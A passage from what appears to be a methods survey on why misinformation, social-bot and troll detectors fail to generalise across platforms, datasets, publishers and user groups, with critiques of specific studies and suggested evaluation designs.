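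Other studies found similar losses. According to *An Exploration of Features to Improve the Generalisability of Fake News Detection* (2025), Alnabhan and Branco (2024) reported accuracy of about 99% on held-out items and a drop of around 30% on several other datasets. *Evaluating Generalizability of Fine-Tuned Models for Fake News Detection* (2022) found that detectors often lost accuracy on unseen datasets but did better when they could decline to label uncertain items. Reports of such scores need to include the share of items labelled, because a detector could score well by labelling only the easy ones.

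### Recent tests of threads and images

Rumour detectors trained on Twitter have also been tested directly on Reddit. In *RumourEval 2019*, Gorrell, Bontcheva and colleagues (2018) proposed adding Reddit threads to a shared Twitter dataset of rumours. In *Rumor Detection by Multi-task Suffix Learning based on Time-series Dual Sentiments*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) later trained and tuned detectors on the dataset's Twitter threads and tested them on its Reddit threads. Their own detector, MSuf, which tracks how the sentiment of replies changes over time, did best among the trained models. BiGCN, which analyses how a post spreads, did worst.

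The ranking is weak evidence about platforms. Liu and colleagues did not match the threads by topic or date, and they did not train a model on Reddit for comparison. The version of the dataset they used has only 445 threads across both platforms. MSuf's macro F1 was just 0.427 on the usual split, which mixes the two platforms, so its score could not fall much further.

In *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?*, Sharma and Patil (2026) studied posts that combine text and images. They trained detectors on each of three datasets and tested them on the other two. The table gives the AUC, averaged over 225 combinations of image model, text model, classifier and method of combining text with images.

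| Tested on | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on MMFakeBench | Trained on MiRAGeNews | Trained on VLDBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMFakeBench | 0.83 | – | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| MiRAGeNews | 0.95 | 0.68 | – | 0.53 |
| VLDBench | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.49 | – |

Models trained on one dataset and tested on another scored 8 to 36 points lower in macro precision, the researchers' main measure, than models trained on the target dataset. The choice of components made little difference. Under transfer, the best image model led the runner-up by only 0.2 points, too little to rank one above the other.

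The datasets contain different kinds of falsehood. MiRAGeNews consists of real and AI-generated news, while VLDBench concerns disinformation in news articles with images. A detector that has learned to spot generated pictures would not necessarily recognise a misleading article with a genuine photo. The AUC of 0.49 for training on MiRAGeNews and testing on VLDBench may therefore reflect the difference between the tasks more than a failure to generalise.

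### Why a drop does not show a platform effect

Most cross-dataset tests change several things at once:

| Test | Platform | Topic | Period | Meaning of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and Rizoiu, Twitter to Reddit | Changes | Changes | Overlaps | Similar |
| Liu and colleagues, Twitter to Reddit | Changes | Not matched | Not matched | Same |
| Ni and colleagues, Twitter15 to PHEME | Same | Partly shared | Similar | Changes |
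| Kochkina and colleagues, PHEME to COVID-RV | Same | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Hoy and Koulouri, between news datasets | News articles throughout | Same | Similar | Differs or unclear |

Large drops in performance occur even when the platform stays the same, so a drop between Twitter and Reddit isn't enough to show a platform effect. The team building the German detector would face this problem if it trained on DeFaktS, which comes from X, and tested on the labelled Telegram messages from MisinfoTeleGraph. A poor result could come from Telegram's style or from differences in subjects, dates, labelling or the share of false posts, which is about 41% in DeFaktS and 85% in the labelled Telegram messages.

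### A matched design

To isolate the platform's effect, a team needs posts about the same claims from the same weeks on both platforms. It could find candidates with the method of Gerard and colleagues, who grouped posts by the similarity of their extracted claims. Annotators judged 91.5% of the sampled group assignments correct. Of the 10,679 groups, 2,943 appeared on one platform at least two days before taking hold on another. The groups have no truth labels, so the team would have to add them.

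The team would take equal numbers of posts per claim from each platform, including posts that dispute the claim. The same annotators would label all of them under one set of rules, ideally without knowing the platform. The team would then reserve some claims for testing and train one model per platform on the rest. Suppose the models reach these AUCs on the reserved claims (the figures are invented):

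| | Tested on X | Tested on Telegram |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on X | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Trained on Telegram | 0.69 | 0.76 |

The model trained on X scores 0.80 on X and 0.70 on Telegram. A model trained on Telegram scores 0.76 there, so 0.06 of the 0.10 drop is transfer loss. The other 0.04 reflects how much harder the Telegram posts are to classify. Because posts about the same claim resemble each other, the uncertainty of these figures depends mainly on the number of claims. The team should therefore calculate margins of error by resampling whole claims.

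The team needs more groups of posts to separate the other causes. Two platforms, two topics and two periods give eight combinations, so 500 posts in each would make 4,000. The team can train a detector on one combination and test it on others that differ in only one respect to estimate each effect separately, then change two at once to see whether they reinforce each other. Testing the effect of labelling rules requires no extra posts, since annotators can label the same ones under both sets of rules.

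Topic and date are the hardest to separate. Kochkina and colleagues consider separating them impossible for new rumours, because a later rumour always concerns something new. Long-running subjects such as vaccines and elections reduce the problem, although the individual claims will still change.

Matching also produces a selected sample, because it includes only claims that reach both platforms. A detector may do better or worse on claims that stay on one. The matched test can show why a detector loses accuracy on Telegram, but the team still has to test it on a random sample of Telegram posts to measure its accuracy there.

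## Testing on other kinds of accounts

A detector can also fail on a familiar platform when the accounts differ from those in its training data. The problem is greatest for account classifiers. Moderators can use them to find likely spreaders of misinformation, and researchers often use them to remove suspected bots before studying how people share news. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* that Botometer, a tool that scores Twitter accounts for signs of automation, reportedly received hundreds of thousands of queries a day.

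Bots and misinformation overlap only partly. One well-known collection of bots consists of harmless accounts that post computer-generated art or list world holidays. Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, point out that studies disagree about how much bots contribute to misinformation, and that state-backed trolls and ordinary users spread it too. A dataset therefore needs separate labels for posts and accounts. *How Do Social Bots Participate in Misinformation Spread?* (2024) introduced such a dataset, but the automated method that labelled the accounts may have missed some bots.

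### Shallow decision trees

Hays and colleagues trained decision trees on each of 11 public datasets of Twitter accounts. A decision tree sorts accounts through a series of yes/no questions about features such as follower counts. They allowed at most four questions per account so that a person could read the whole tree, and preferred shorter trees when the scores were close. Each tree used only the types of information available to the best published model for that dataset.

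The table compares accuracies. The last column, calculated from the size of each class, shows the accuracy of giving every account the more common label.

| Dataset | Most questions per account | Decision tree | Best published model | Same label for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| twibot-2020 | 1 | 82% | 87% | 56% |
| feedback-2019 | 3 | 80% | 81% | 73% |
| rtbust-2019 | 4 | 71% | 93% | 51% |
| pan-2019 | 2 | 92% | 95% | 50% |
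| midterm-2018 | 1 | 97% | 98% | 84% |
| stock-2018 | 3 | 80% | – | 53% |
| cresci-2017 | 1 | 98% | 100% | 76% |
| gilani-2017 | 3 | 77% | 86% | 57% |
| cresci-2015 | 3 | 98% | 99% | 63% |
| yang-2013 | 4 | 96% | 99% | 91% |
| caverlee-2011 | 2 | 91% | 99% | 54% |

In cresci-2017, one of the most widely used bot-detection datasets, checking whether an account has ever tweeted the word "earthquake" is enough to tell genuine accounts from bots. The genuine accounts came from an earlier project on detecting natural disasters through social media, in which an automated account replied to people who had tweeted the word and asked them for details. On Twitter at large, the same rule would label almost everybody a bot, because few people have ever tweeted the word.

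The single question for twibot-2020 is whether Twitter had verified the account. The collectors started from well-known verified users and followed their connections to other accounts, which probably brought in many more verified users. They automatically labelled verified accounts as human. Crowdworkers labelled the rest, and the collectors dropped accounts on which the workers disagreed too much. The rule is also out of date, because Twitter began selling verification in 2022.

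For caverlee-2011, an account's creation date is an important feature. The collectors gathered active spam accounts for about eight months from December 2009, and few of these were created more than a month before collection began. This may be because spam accounts don't last long on Twitter, but a rule tied to those dates is useless for any other period.

The close scores on feedback-2019 and yang-2013 are weaker evidence, since neither the tree nor the best model does much better than giving every account the same label. The large gap on rtbust-2019 is also hard to interpret. The dataset's creators identified bots by suspicious retweet timing, and the best published model used that timing, but Hays and colleagues did not have the timing data. A short tree might have done much better with those data.

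### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Hays and colleagues tested whether a classifier trained on one dataset would work on the others, as it should if simple rules succeed because bots really are easy to recognise. They trained random forests on four counts that nearly all the datasets include: an account's followers, the accounts it follows, its tweets, and the Twitter lists that include it. Most forests did no better than guessing on a dataset they had not seen. Some did clearly worse than guessing, which can happen if the bots are the busiest accounts in one dataset and the quietest in another.

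They then trained on all the datasets but one. The table gives balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 0.50.

| Dataset left out | Score on the datasets used for training | Score on the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| twibot-2020 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| feedback-2019 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| rtbust-2019 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| midterm-2018 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| stock-2018 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| cresci-2017 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
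| gilani-2017 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| cresci-2015 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| yang-2013 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| caverlee-2011 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

Three datasets are exceptions. Two of them, cresci-2015 and cresci-2017, contain the same set of purchased fake followers, so when one is left out, some of its bots remain in the training data. Repeating the test without the shared accounts would show how much the Cresci scores depend on them. Hays and colleagues attribute the good result on the third, midterm-2018, to similar collection and labelling methods.

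The averages don't show how much the forest's errors differed between datasets. The paper's other scores imply that, when tested on yang-2013, the forest caught nearly all the bots but also flagged about three quarters of the genuine accounts, while on twibot-2020 it found only about a third of the bots and flagged roughly 23% of the genuine accounts.

Suppose researchers applied a filter with those twibot-2020 error rates to 10,000 accounts that had shared a rumour, 500 of which were bots. The filter would remove about 165 of the bots and almost 2,200 people. If it mostly removed people with new or little-used accounts, it would introduce a selection bias of its own by skewing the sample towards established users.

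### Why more datasets may not help

The detectors may transfer poorly because each dataset contains a different type of bot. Some developers therefore train a specialised classifier for each type and combine the results. Hays and colleagues tested this idea by grouping bots from several datasets by type and training a short decision tree to distinguish each group from an equal number of genuine accounts, so guessing would be right half the time.

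| Type of bot | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Political | 100% |
| Fake followers | 94% |
| Spammers | 89% |
| Self-declared | 88% |
| Simple | 86% |
| Other | 76% |
| Financial | 73% |

These scores look encouraging, but some of the groups are very narrow. There were few political bots, and one person ran them all. The trees could also identify which dataset a bot of a given type came from. They classified 97% of spammers into the correct one of seven datasets (balanced accuracy 0.75). One group of spammers, for example, mostly tweeted in Italian, and another had liked several tweets when the rest had not. For fake followers, one question separated the two datasets with 97% accuracy.

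If the spammers in seven datasets differ this much, an eighth collected in the same way will probably add another small cluster of spammers and leave most others uncovered. Hays and colleagues conclude that adding many more such datasets would not help classifiers generalize much better. They infer this from existing datasets, so a new one could still help if its creators sampled accounts more widely.

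### The reply from bot researchers

Cresci and colleagues, some of whom created cresci-2017, agree that classifiers trained on labelled accounts generalise poorly, and say the field had known this for years. But they argue that using the word "earthquake" is information leakage, because the rule relies on knowing how the dataset was built, and nobody has such knowledge about unknown bots. They also consider it unfair to compare a decision tree tailored to one dataset with a general detector.

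Hays and colleagues explicitly did not propose the trees as detectors, which weakens both objections. The trees still work as a test of the data, and the reply accepts that they reveal some bias. A detector that reads tweets could learn to rely on the word "earthquake" without anyone intending it. Verification status was also visible on every profile.

The reply is more persuasive about the experiment's limits. Hays and colleagues tested only supervised models, which learn from labelled accounts. Some detectors instead look for groups of accounts that behave alike and need no labels for training, so the study provides little evidence about how well those detectors generalise. Their developers still need labelled accounts to measure accuracy, though, and a biased dataset can make that measurement misleading.

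Cresci and colleagues also argue that nobody can build an unbiased sample of bots, because operators try to stay hidden and run bots in groups with a shared purpose, so the bots in a group resemble each other. This is a good explanation for narrow samples of bots, but not for the "earthquake" and verification rules, which arose from the choice of genuine accounts. Researchers can sample genuine accounts more broadly, so that half of a dataset is usually easier to improve.

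*Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) goes further, arguing that studies relying on Botometer had actually investigated false positives, and that no one had yet produced a credible example of a malicious social bot. Cresci and colleagues respond by citing cases in which platforms removed accounts that researchers had identified. Those cases show that bot detection can find real operations, but not how many genuine users the same tools flagged.

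### Learning from a list of known trolls

A troll classifier trained on a published list has a related weakness called seed-list bias. It learns what the listed accounts have in common, including whatever made them easy to find. If trolls missing from the list are among the "genuine" examples, the classifier also learns to treat their behaviour as normal.

Xiao and Mayer examined one such classifier closely. TrollMagnifier, published by Saeed and colleagues in 2022, looks for Reddit accounts that behave like Russian trolls the company had identified. It uses six features. Four count an account's comments near known trolls:

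- on posts that trolls had commented on
- on posts that trolls had started
- in direct reply to a troll's post
- in reply to a troll's comments under a troll's post

The other two concern posts with the same title as a troll's post. None of the six includes the time of an action, so the classifier cannot detect whether accounts acted together.

Xiao and Mayer reproduced the published results with the original team's data and code, then examined each feature separately. Only the first, comments on posts that trolls had commented on, consistently gave an accuracy above 60%, and most of the others did no better than guessing. Xiao and Mayer suggest that sorting the accounts by hand might work as well or better. They could not check whether the flagged accounts looked like trolls, because the data no longer contained account names.

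The feature that contributed most to the result is a weak sign of deception. If a troll leaves one comment in a thread with 3,000 participants, the count goes up for all of them. A new operation whose members avoid the known trolls would score close to zero on the comment features, no matter how deceptive its posts were. TrollMagnifier acknowledges that its method cannot detect new kinds of trolling and needs a fresh list for each task. The same caution applies to the posting hours of state-linked accounts described earlier.

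### Adaptive bots and bots run by language models

Most of the datasets above predate cheap language models. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) describes a common worry that repetition and awkward phrasing exposed older bots only because their operators relied on templates and crude paraphrasing tools, and that language models remove those signs. However, much of the evidence it cites comes from phishing messages, and recent tests on social media accounts show more mixed results.

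*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) used data from a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network. The network's 80 bots ran four influence campaigns. A reinforcement-learning program controlled them, with rewards for influencing people and penalties for suspension. The researchers trained two detectors on older Twitter datasets and applied them to the new accounts without adjusting them.

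| Detector | Trained on | Accuracy on that dataset | Accuracy on the new accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BotBuster | TwiBot-20 | 81.9% | 55.8% |
| BotBuster | cresci-2017 | 97.1% | 51.9% |
| BotBuster | caverlee-2011 | 89.9% | 42.9% |
| RFS | TwiBot-20 | 74.6% | 47.4% |
| RFS | cresci-2017 | 95.7% | 38.5% |
| RFS | caverlee-2011 | 86.0% | 51.3% |

These scores are close to what guessing would produce. The version of RFS trained on caverlee-2011 flagged every account, so its precision of 0.513 implies that about half of the accounts in the comparison were bots. Selection bias in the old datasets may have caused the low scores, but other possible causes are that the platform was also new and that the bots had learned to evade RFS.

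Retraining on the new accounts raised RFS's accuracy to 71.9% and BotBuster's to 60.5%. But La Gatta and colleagues split the accounts at random, so bots from the same four campaigns could appear in both the training and test sets. The improvement therefore does not show that either detector would identify bots from a campaign absent from its training data.

Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026) report a much better result in *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning*. They trained detectors on 13 older datasets and tested them on two later ones, TwiBot-2020 (twibot-2020 above) and Fox-2023, which contains malicious accounts run by language models. Their method, MGDIL, turns each profile into text and has a language model summarise the account's posts. It then trains a smaller model to separate bots from people while discouraging it from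 using clues to which dataset an account came from. The table gives macro F1 for MGDIL and some of the alternatives.

| Detector | Input | TwiBot-2020 | Fox-2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Profile data | 60.4 | 23.4 |
| RoBERTa | Posts | 48.9 | 79.9 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, prompted | Profile and posts | 47.1 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted | Profile and posts | 38.5 | 56.9 |
| MGDIL | Profile and summary of posts | 76.7 | 94.1 |

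MGDIL's accuracy was 79.8% on TwiBot-2020 and 96.4% on Fox-2023, so detectors don't always transfer poorly between bot datasets. RoBERTa, which read only posts, also did far better on Fox-2023 than the random forest, which used only profiles. The text in this collection was therefore still useful for detection, despite a language model's involvement. However, the bots in Fox-2023 may share traits that other operators' bots lack.

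Classifying TwiBot-2020 accounts by verification status alone gives 82% accuracy, slightly more than MGDIL achieved. MGDIL's training data include Verified-2019 and Celebrity-2019, a set of verified celebrities, so it may have learned to treat verified accounts as human. Testing it only on unverified accounts would show whether it can tell humans from bots without relying on verification.

### Checks to run on an account classifier

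1. Train decision trees with one to four questions on the dataset and compare each question with the way the accounts were collected. If a question matches a collection rule, test the classifier on accounts for which the answer is always the same, such as unverified accounts only.
2. Remove accounts that appear in more than one dataset, then leave out each dataset in turn. Report recall and the false positive rate separately.
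3. Take bots of one type from several datasets and train a short tree to predict the source. If it succeeds easily, do not count those datasets as repeated samples of the same population.
4. With a list of known trolls, keep an entire operation out of the training data, along with any features that measure contact with its members. Also score accounts that never interacted with anyone on the list.
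5. Before using the classifier as a filter, have people check random samples of both flagged and unflagged accounts from the new study. They should judge signs of automation or coordination without considering whether they agree with the posts, because people tend to suspect accounts with opposing views of being bots. Then repeat the study's main analysis with several thresholds and with no filter at all.

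## Testing on unseen publishers and user groups

Classifiers trained on bot datasets could often score well by recognising how an account had entered the dataset. Detectors trained on news articles can similarly score well by recognising the publisher, because each outlet has its own bylines, sentence lengths and usual subjects. Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026), in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, note that standard methods can identify a text's author from writing style with high accuracy, even among many candidates. Telling one news agency from a handful of conspiracy sites is easier.

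Many datasets contain few publishers because fact-checkers mostly examine false stories. Dataset builders who rely on fact-checkers' verdicts have too few true articles, so they add more from a few mainstream outlets. According to a survey of datasets by Verhoeven and colleagues, CoAID's true articles come from nine publishers. QProp draws on 104 publishers, but only ten of them supply its propaganda. Paying crowdworkers to rewrite true articles as false ones doesn't avoid the problem, since a model can learn to tell the crowdworkers' writing from the journalists'.

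### Articles with altered facts

Xiao and Mayer tested a detector that Nasir and colleagues published in 2021, a neural network trained on articles labelled true or false. They reproduced its 99.5% accuracy on the ISOT dataset, whose true articles all come from Reuters. On FA-KES, a set of 804 articles about the Syrian war, the detector was 52.1% accurate, slightly worse than calling every article true (53.0%).

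They then collected excerpts of 100 to 300 words from 100 recent Reuters articles and 100 from the *New York Times*. In a second version of each set, they made half the articles false by changing names, negating verbs and altering statistics, while keeping the style. The table gives the accuracy and error rates reported in the paper.

| Test set | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
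|---|---|---|---|
| FA-KES | 0.521 | 0.151 | 0.843 |
| Reuters, unedited | 0.727 | 0.71 | – |
| *New York Times*, unedited | 0.673 | 0.705 | – |
| Reuters, half altered | 0.507 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| *New York Times*, half altered | 0.492 | 0.735 | 0.286 |

The detector did no better than guessing on the half-altered sets. Xiao and Mayer (2025), in *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix*, conclude that it does not capture what the articles mean and that style probably overrides any other signal.

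The first conclusion is well supported, but the evidence about house style is less clear. The detector passed 73% of the unedited Reuters articles and 67% of those from the *Times*, a difference that was not statistically significant. If it had simply learned that Reuters articles are true, it should have passed nearly all the Reuters articles and flagged most of the *Times* ones. But with only 100 articles per publisher, the test could not rule out a moderate effect. The true difference could lie anywhere from about 7 points in favour of the *Times* to 18 in favour of Reuters. The detector also flagged more than a quarter of the Reuters articles, so newer subjects or the short excerpts probably mattered too.

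The error rates could help settle the question, but the paper's text and the notes to its published code, CITP's *sok_misinformation*, define them in opposite ways. The text treats a "positive" as an article classified as true, and concludes that the detector called every true Reuters article false. In the notes, a positive is an article flagged as false. The FA-KES figures fit the notes better, because that definition implies an accuracy of 52.4%, close to the reported 52.1%, while the text's definition implies 48.2%.

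If the notes are right, the detector flagged almost none of the articles in the half-altered Reuters set, true or false, and over 70% of both kinds in the *Times* set. A detector that relied on house style would produce this pattern. But the rates for the unedited sets still make no sense, because a detector that wrongly flagged 71% of true Reuters articles would be 29% accurate, not 73%. Xiao and Mayer have released their data and code, so other researchers can rerun the test. Until someone does, the safest conclusion is that altering the facts hardly changed the detector's output. Under either definition, it flagged altered and unaltered articles from the same outlet at rates within about two points of each other.

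### Detectors that rate whole sites

Publisher-level detectors can learn shortcuts from data other than text. Xiao and Mayer describe a detector that used hosting and domain registration data. All the real news sites in its training list were still online, compared with 34% of the misinformation sites, so the detector may have learned to recognise abandoned websites. It performed much worse when its developers tested it in real time. They attribute the drop mainly to differences between the experimental data and the live web, where most sites carry no news.

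Adding other kinds of data does not necessarily make such a detector less dependent on style. Xiao and Mayer reran a 2018 system by Baly and colleagues, which rated 1,066 news sites from their articles, web traffic, social media accounts and Wikipedia pages. On 11 of 12 test sets, using only the text of the articles and Wikipedia pages worked about as well as using all the data.

### How misinfo-general separates publishers

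Verhoeven and colleagues built misinfo-general to measure how detectors perform when the publishers in the test set are new or of a different kind from those in the training set. They started with 7.2 million articles from the NELA collections, which cover 2017 to 2022. They removed news aggregators, social media sites, duplicates, badly formed texts and non-English articles, leaving 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers. To make publishers harder to recognise, they masked web addresses, Twitter handles and each outlet's references to itself, though some bylines and donation requests remain.

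The labels come from Media Bias/Fact Check, a volunteer-run website that rates news publishers. The researchers counted an article as unreliable if the site classed its publisher as a "questionable source" (extreme bias or propaganda), "conspiracy-pseudoscience" or "satire". Reliable publishers supply 61% to 76% of the articles, depending on the year.

The detector is DeBERTa-v3, a language model that reads at most the first 512 word pieces of each article. The researchers kept most of its weights fixed and trained a new classifier on top. They used about 70% of the articles for training and 20% for testing. The remaining 10% came from the same kind of material as the training set and were used to calculate the "familiar" score in the table. They made most splits separately for each year but combined all years for the Covid-19 test. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients (MCC).

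| Split | What the test set contains | MCC, familiar | MCC, test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Articles chosen at random | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Time | Publishers from the training set, in other years | 0.46 | 0.33 | −0.13 |
| Event | Articles with Covid-19 keywords | 0.43 | 0.46 | +0.03 |
| Topic | The smallest of ten topic groups, about 20% of articles | 0.46 | 0.38 | −0.08 |
| Publisher | The least prolific publishers, about 20% of articles | 0.48 | 0.37 | −0.10 |
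| Political leaning | All left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 | −0.19 |
| Political leaning | All right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 | −0.37 |
| Misinformation type | Conspiracy and pseudoscience sites, plus reliable articles | 0.43 | 0.42 | −0.01 |
| Misinformation type | Questionable sources, plus reliable articles | 0.43 | 0.23 | −0.20 |

For the tests of political leaning, the training set included publishers from the centre and from the side opposite the one tested. The publisher split included every political leaning in both the training and test sets so that politics would not affect the result.

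### What the splits measure

The detector's score fell by 0.10 on unseen publishers, less than Verhoeven and colleagues had expected. They suggest that the training publishers were varied enough for the detector to learn more general patterns. Consistent with this, the drop grew to about 0.5 when they trained on only the most prolific publisher of each type. They also note that the average across articles hides poor results for small publishers, because the most prolific tenth of publishers write 40–60% of each year's articles.

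The publisher split also tests only the least prolific outlets. In a separate experiment, the researchers retrained the detector on 2021 data 15 times, leaving each publisher out of five of those runs. Leaving a publisher out made little difference for most publishers, but it made the detector much less confident of the correct label for some of the largest reliable ones, including the BBC and CBS News. A team that expects a major new outlet to enter its feed should therefore hold out large publishers as well as small ones.

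Detectors trained on any year from 2020 to 2022 scored between 0.45 and 0.47 on the other two years, about the same as on their own, so the passage of time alone doesn't explain the drop in scores between years. Detectors trained on other years did worst on the articles from 2017, scoring only 0.26 to 0.34. The 2017 collection shares few publishers with the later ones, and the researchers suspect that such differences between collections matter more than changes in how publishers write.

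The detector easily recognised conspiracy and pseudoscience sites even when it had not been trained on any. Verhoeven and colleagues think this is because such sites cover distinctive topics, while questionable sources imitate reliable news.

### The loss on right-leaning publishers

Holding out right-leaning publishers caused the largest drop in performance, but it also changed how many unreliable articles the detector was trained and tested on. Right-leaning sites supply far more of the unreliable articles than left-leaning ones, so removing them left the detector with fewer unreliable examples to learn from. The published F1 scores and MCC imply that roughly 14% of the articles from familiar publishers were unreliable, compared with about 60% of those from right-leaning publishers. These figures are approximate because the published scores combine several years.

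The MCC depends on the share of unreliable articles, so it would have fallen even if the detector's error rates had been the same on both sets, but only from 0.56 to about 0.48. Most of the fall to 0.19 came from missed unreliable articles, as recall on them dropped from around 45% to 15%. The experiment cannot show how much of this was due to unfamiliar political language and how much to the shortage of unreliable examples. The researchers could separate the two by removing the same number of unreliable articles at random, without regard to politics, and comparing the results.

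### Small publishers and political leaning

A publisher's political leaning affected the detector's errors even when the training data included publishers of every kind. Verhoeven and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results of the random split to estimate how a publisher's characteristics affected the share of its articles that the detector labelled correctly. The table gives the median accuracy this model predicts for each group.

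| Publisher type | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 86.2% | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| Questionable source | 46.1% | 46.1% | 30.9% |
| Conspiracy or pseudoscience | 32.5% | 79.4% | 31.2% |
| Satire | 7.1% | – | 14.1% |

The detector would wrongly flag about 21% of articles from a typical reliable right-leaning publisher, compared with 14% on the left and 7% in the centre. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that it discriminates against publishers of a particular political group. The false positives support this, but the detector also missed more articles from questionable right-leaning sources than from questionable left-leaning ones. It is therefore worse at distinguishing reliable from unreliable articles for right-leaning publishers than for left-leaning ones. Raising the threshold for right-leaning publishers would flag fewer reliable articles but miss even more unreliable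 ones.

Each tenfold increase in a publisher's training articles also multiplied the odds of a correct label by 1.91. A publisher with 1,000 articles would therefore have about 3.65 times (1.91 squared) the odds of one with ten. The paper gives 3.82 and describes it as a difference in likelihood, but the figure is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If the detector correctly labelled half of the smaller publisher's articles, it would correctly label about 78% of the larger one's, other things being equal.

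This pattern suggests that the detector has partly memorised individual publishers. To test this, Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same kind of model to predict each article's publisher. The model's MCC was only 0.18, and it did much better than chance only for the most prolific outlets. Recognising exact publishers therefore cannot explain all of the detector's performance. The detector could still recognise a type of publisher, such as a partisan blog, without identifying the specific one.

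### Reputation and the truth of an article

A high score on misinfo-general shows that a detector can predict a publisher's rating, not that it can judge whether an article is true. Torabi Asr and Taboada (2018) ran an early test of this difference in *The Data Challenge in Misinformation Detection*. They trained a word-frequency model on articles from a few sources, each labelled by reputation as trusted, satire, hoax or propaganda. Its F1 was 0.96 on the data used for tuning and 0.75 on articles from other websites.

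They then applied it to 1,380 articles about the 2016 US election that experts had checked individually. It labelled more of the mostly true articles than the mostly false ones as trusted, but the difference was negligible, and "hoax" was its most common label for both. It did better on 145 articles that were linked from the fact-checking site Snopes and covered a wide range of subjects. Reputation labels may thus help a detector find suspicious subjects and language, but they are less useful for telling true from false articles about the same event.

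In a smaller check of their own labels, Verhoeven and colleagues read 157 articles from different types of publisher and judged 30 of them (19%) to be non-credible. Of these, 26 came from questionable or conspiracy publishers, so the labels contain some information about individual articles. But if such publishers supplied about half of the sample, roughly two thirds of their articles showed no clear violation of journalistic standards. A detector that correctly passed these articles would score lower on the benchmark.

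The researchers took the ratings from the website in October 2024, between two and seven years after the articles came out, so some may reflect a publisher's later conduct. The ratings also reflect a US-centred view, and the researchers expect ratings to differ across cultures. They defend publisher labels by arguing that a change which makes a detector worse at predicting reputation will probably also make it worse at judging articles. This is plausible, but it can't be tested with misinfo-general. A team that wants to use the benchmark for an article-level detector should label a few hundred articles individually, including reliable ones from poorly rated publishers, and check whether the same splits cause similar losses.

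### Groups of users

An unrepresentative sample of users can cause similar problems in a detector for social media posts. If most of the training posts are in English, the detector has few examples of how people phrase rumours in other languages. It will probably miss more false posts in those languages, and it may flag harmless posts because their wording is unfamiliar. If the false posts come mainly from one country and the true ones from another, the detector can learn to classify posts by their language or local place names instead of their claims.

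Political communities differ in vocabulary. When fact-checkers have examined mostly false claims from one community, its slogans become associated with falsehood in the labeled data, much as Biden's name did in TruthSeeker2023. A detector trained on that data will flag too many of the community's accurate posts and may miss false posts from its opponents.

Very active users can distort both training and testing. Suppose 1,000 people wrote the 10,000 posts in a test set, and the 50 most active wrote 6,000 of them. If the detector labels 95% of those 50 users' posts correctly and 70% of everyone else's, its accuracy is 85% per post but only about 71% when averaged over users. The high score on active users may be an artefact if the training set included their other posts, so it is best to keep each account's posts in only one of the two sets.

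These effects are easy to predict but hard to quantify, because studies that report a detector's error rates by users' language, country or political community seem to be scarce. Misinfo-general does not provide these rates, since its political groups consist of publishers and it contains only English news articles. Verhoeven and colleagues think that the poor transfer between political leanings suggests poor transfer between cultures too, but they could not test this.

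Many multilingual datasets are too small to provide the missing figures. Nearly all items in FakeCovid are false, and it averages at most two true items per language, far too few to estimate how often a detector wrongly flags accurate posts.

### Differences between groups of labellers

There is more direct evidence that the people who label data differ by political group. In *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026), liberal and conservative participants were less accurate at detecting biased wording in statements that matched their own politics. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that crowdworkers' ability to tell true statements from false ones varied with their political views but not with the party they identified with. Both results matter for the labels used to train and test detectors, though neither is about a detector.

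If all the annotators belong to one community, the same mistakes can enter the training and test labels. A detector that reproduces those mistakes will then appear accurate. Recruiting annotators from several communities helps reveal disagreements between them but does not always resolve them. Yee (2025), in *The Limits of Machine Learning Models of Misinformation*, argues that people judge misinformation by the standards of their own communities, and that those standards change. This is a stronger objection to labels such as "misleading" than to labels for specific factual claims, such as the date of an election. For contested labels, a team should publish how much annotators agreed within and between groups, along with the final label.

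### How to report results by group

A team should choose its groups before looking at the results, because if it compares 20 groups that do not differ, on average about one will look significantly different by chance at the usual 5% level. For each group, it should report the numbers of true and false posts, the false positive rate and the recall, with a margin of error for each rate. The table does this for the German-language detector described earlier, with invented figures and 95% intervals in brackets.

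| Country of account | True posts | Wrongly flagged | False posts | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1,600 | 8.0% (6.8–9.4%) | 400 | 80% (76–84%) |
| Austria | 240 | 15.0% (11.0–20.1%) | 60 | 70% (57–80%) |
| Switzerland | 40 | 15.0% (7.1–29.1%) | 10 | 70% (40–89%) |
| All | 1,880 | 9.0% (7.8–10.4%) | 470 | 79% (75–82%) |

The overall false positive rate of 9.0% is close to Germany's because Germany supplies 85% of the posts. The detector wrongly flags almost twice the share of true posts in Austria as in Germany, and the two countries' intervals do not overlap. Switzerland has the same rate as Austria, but with only 40 true posts in the sample, its actual rate could be as low as Germany's. The team would need about 540 true Swiss posts to estimate a rate of 15% to within three percentage points.

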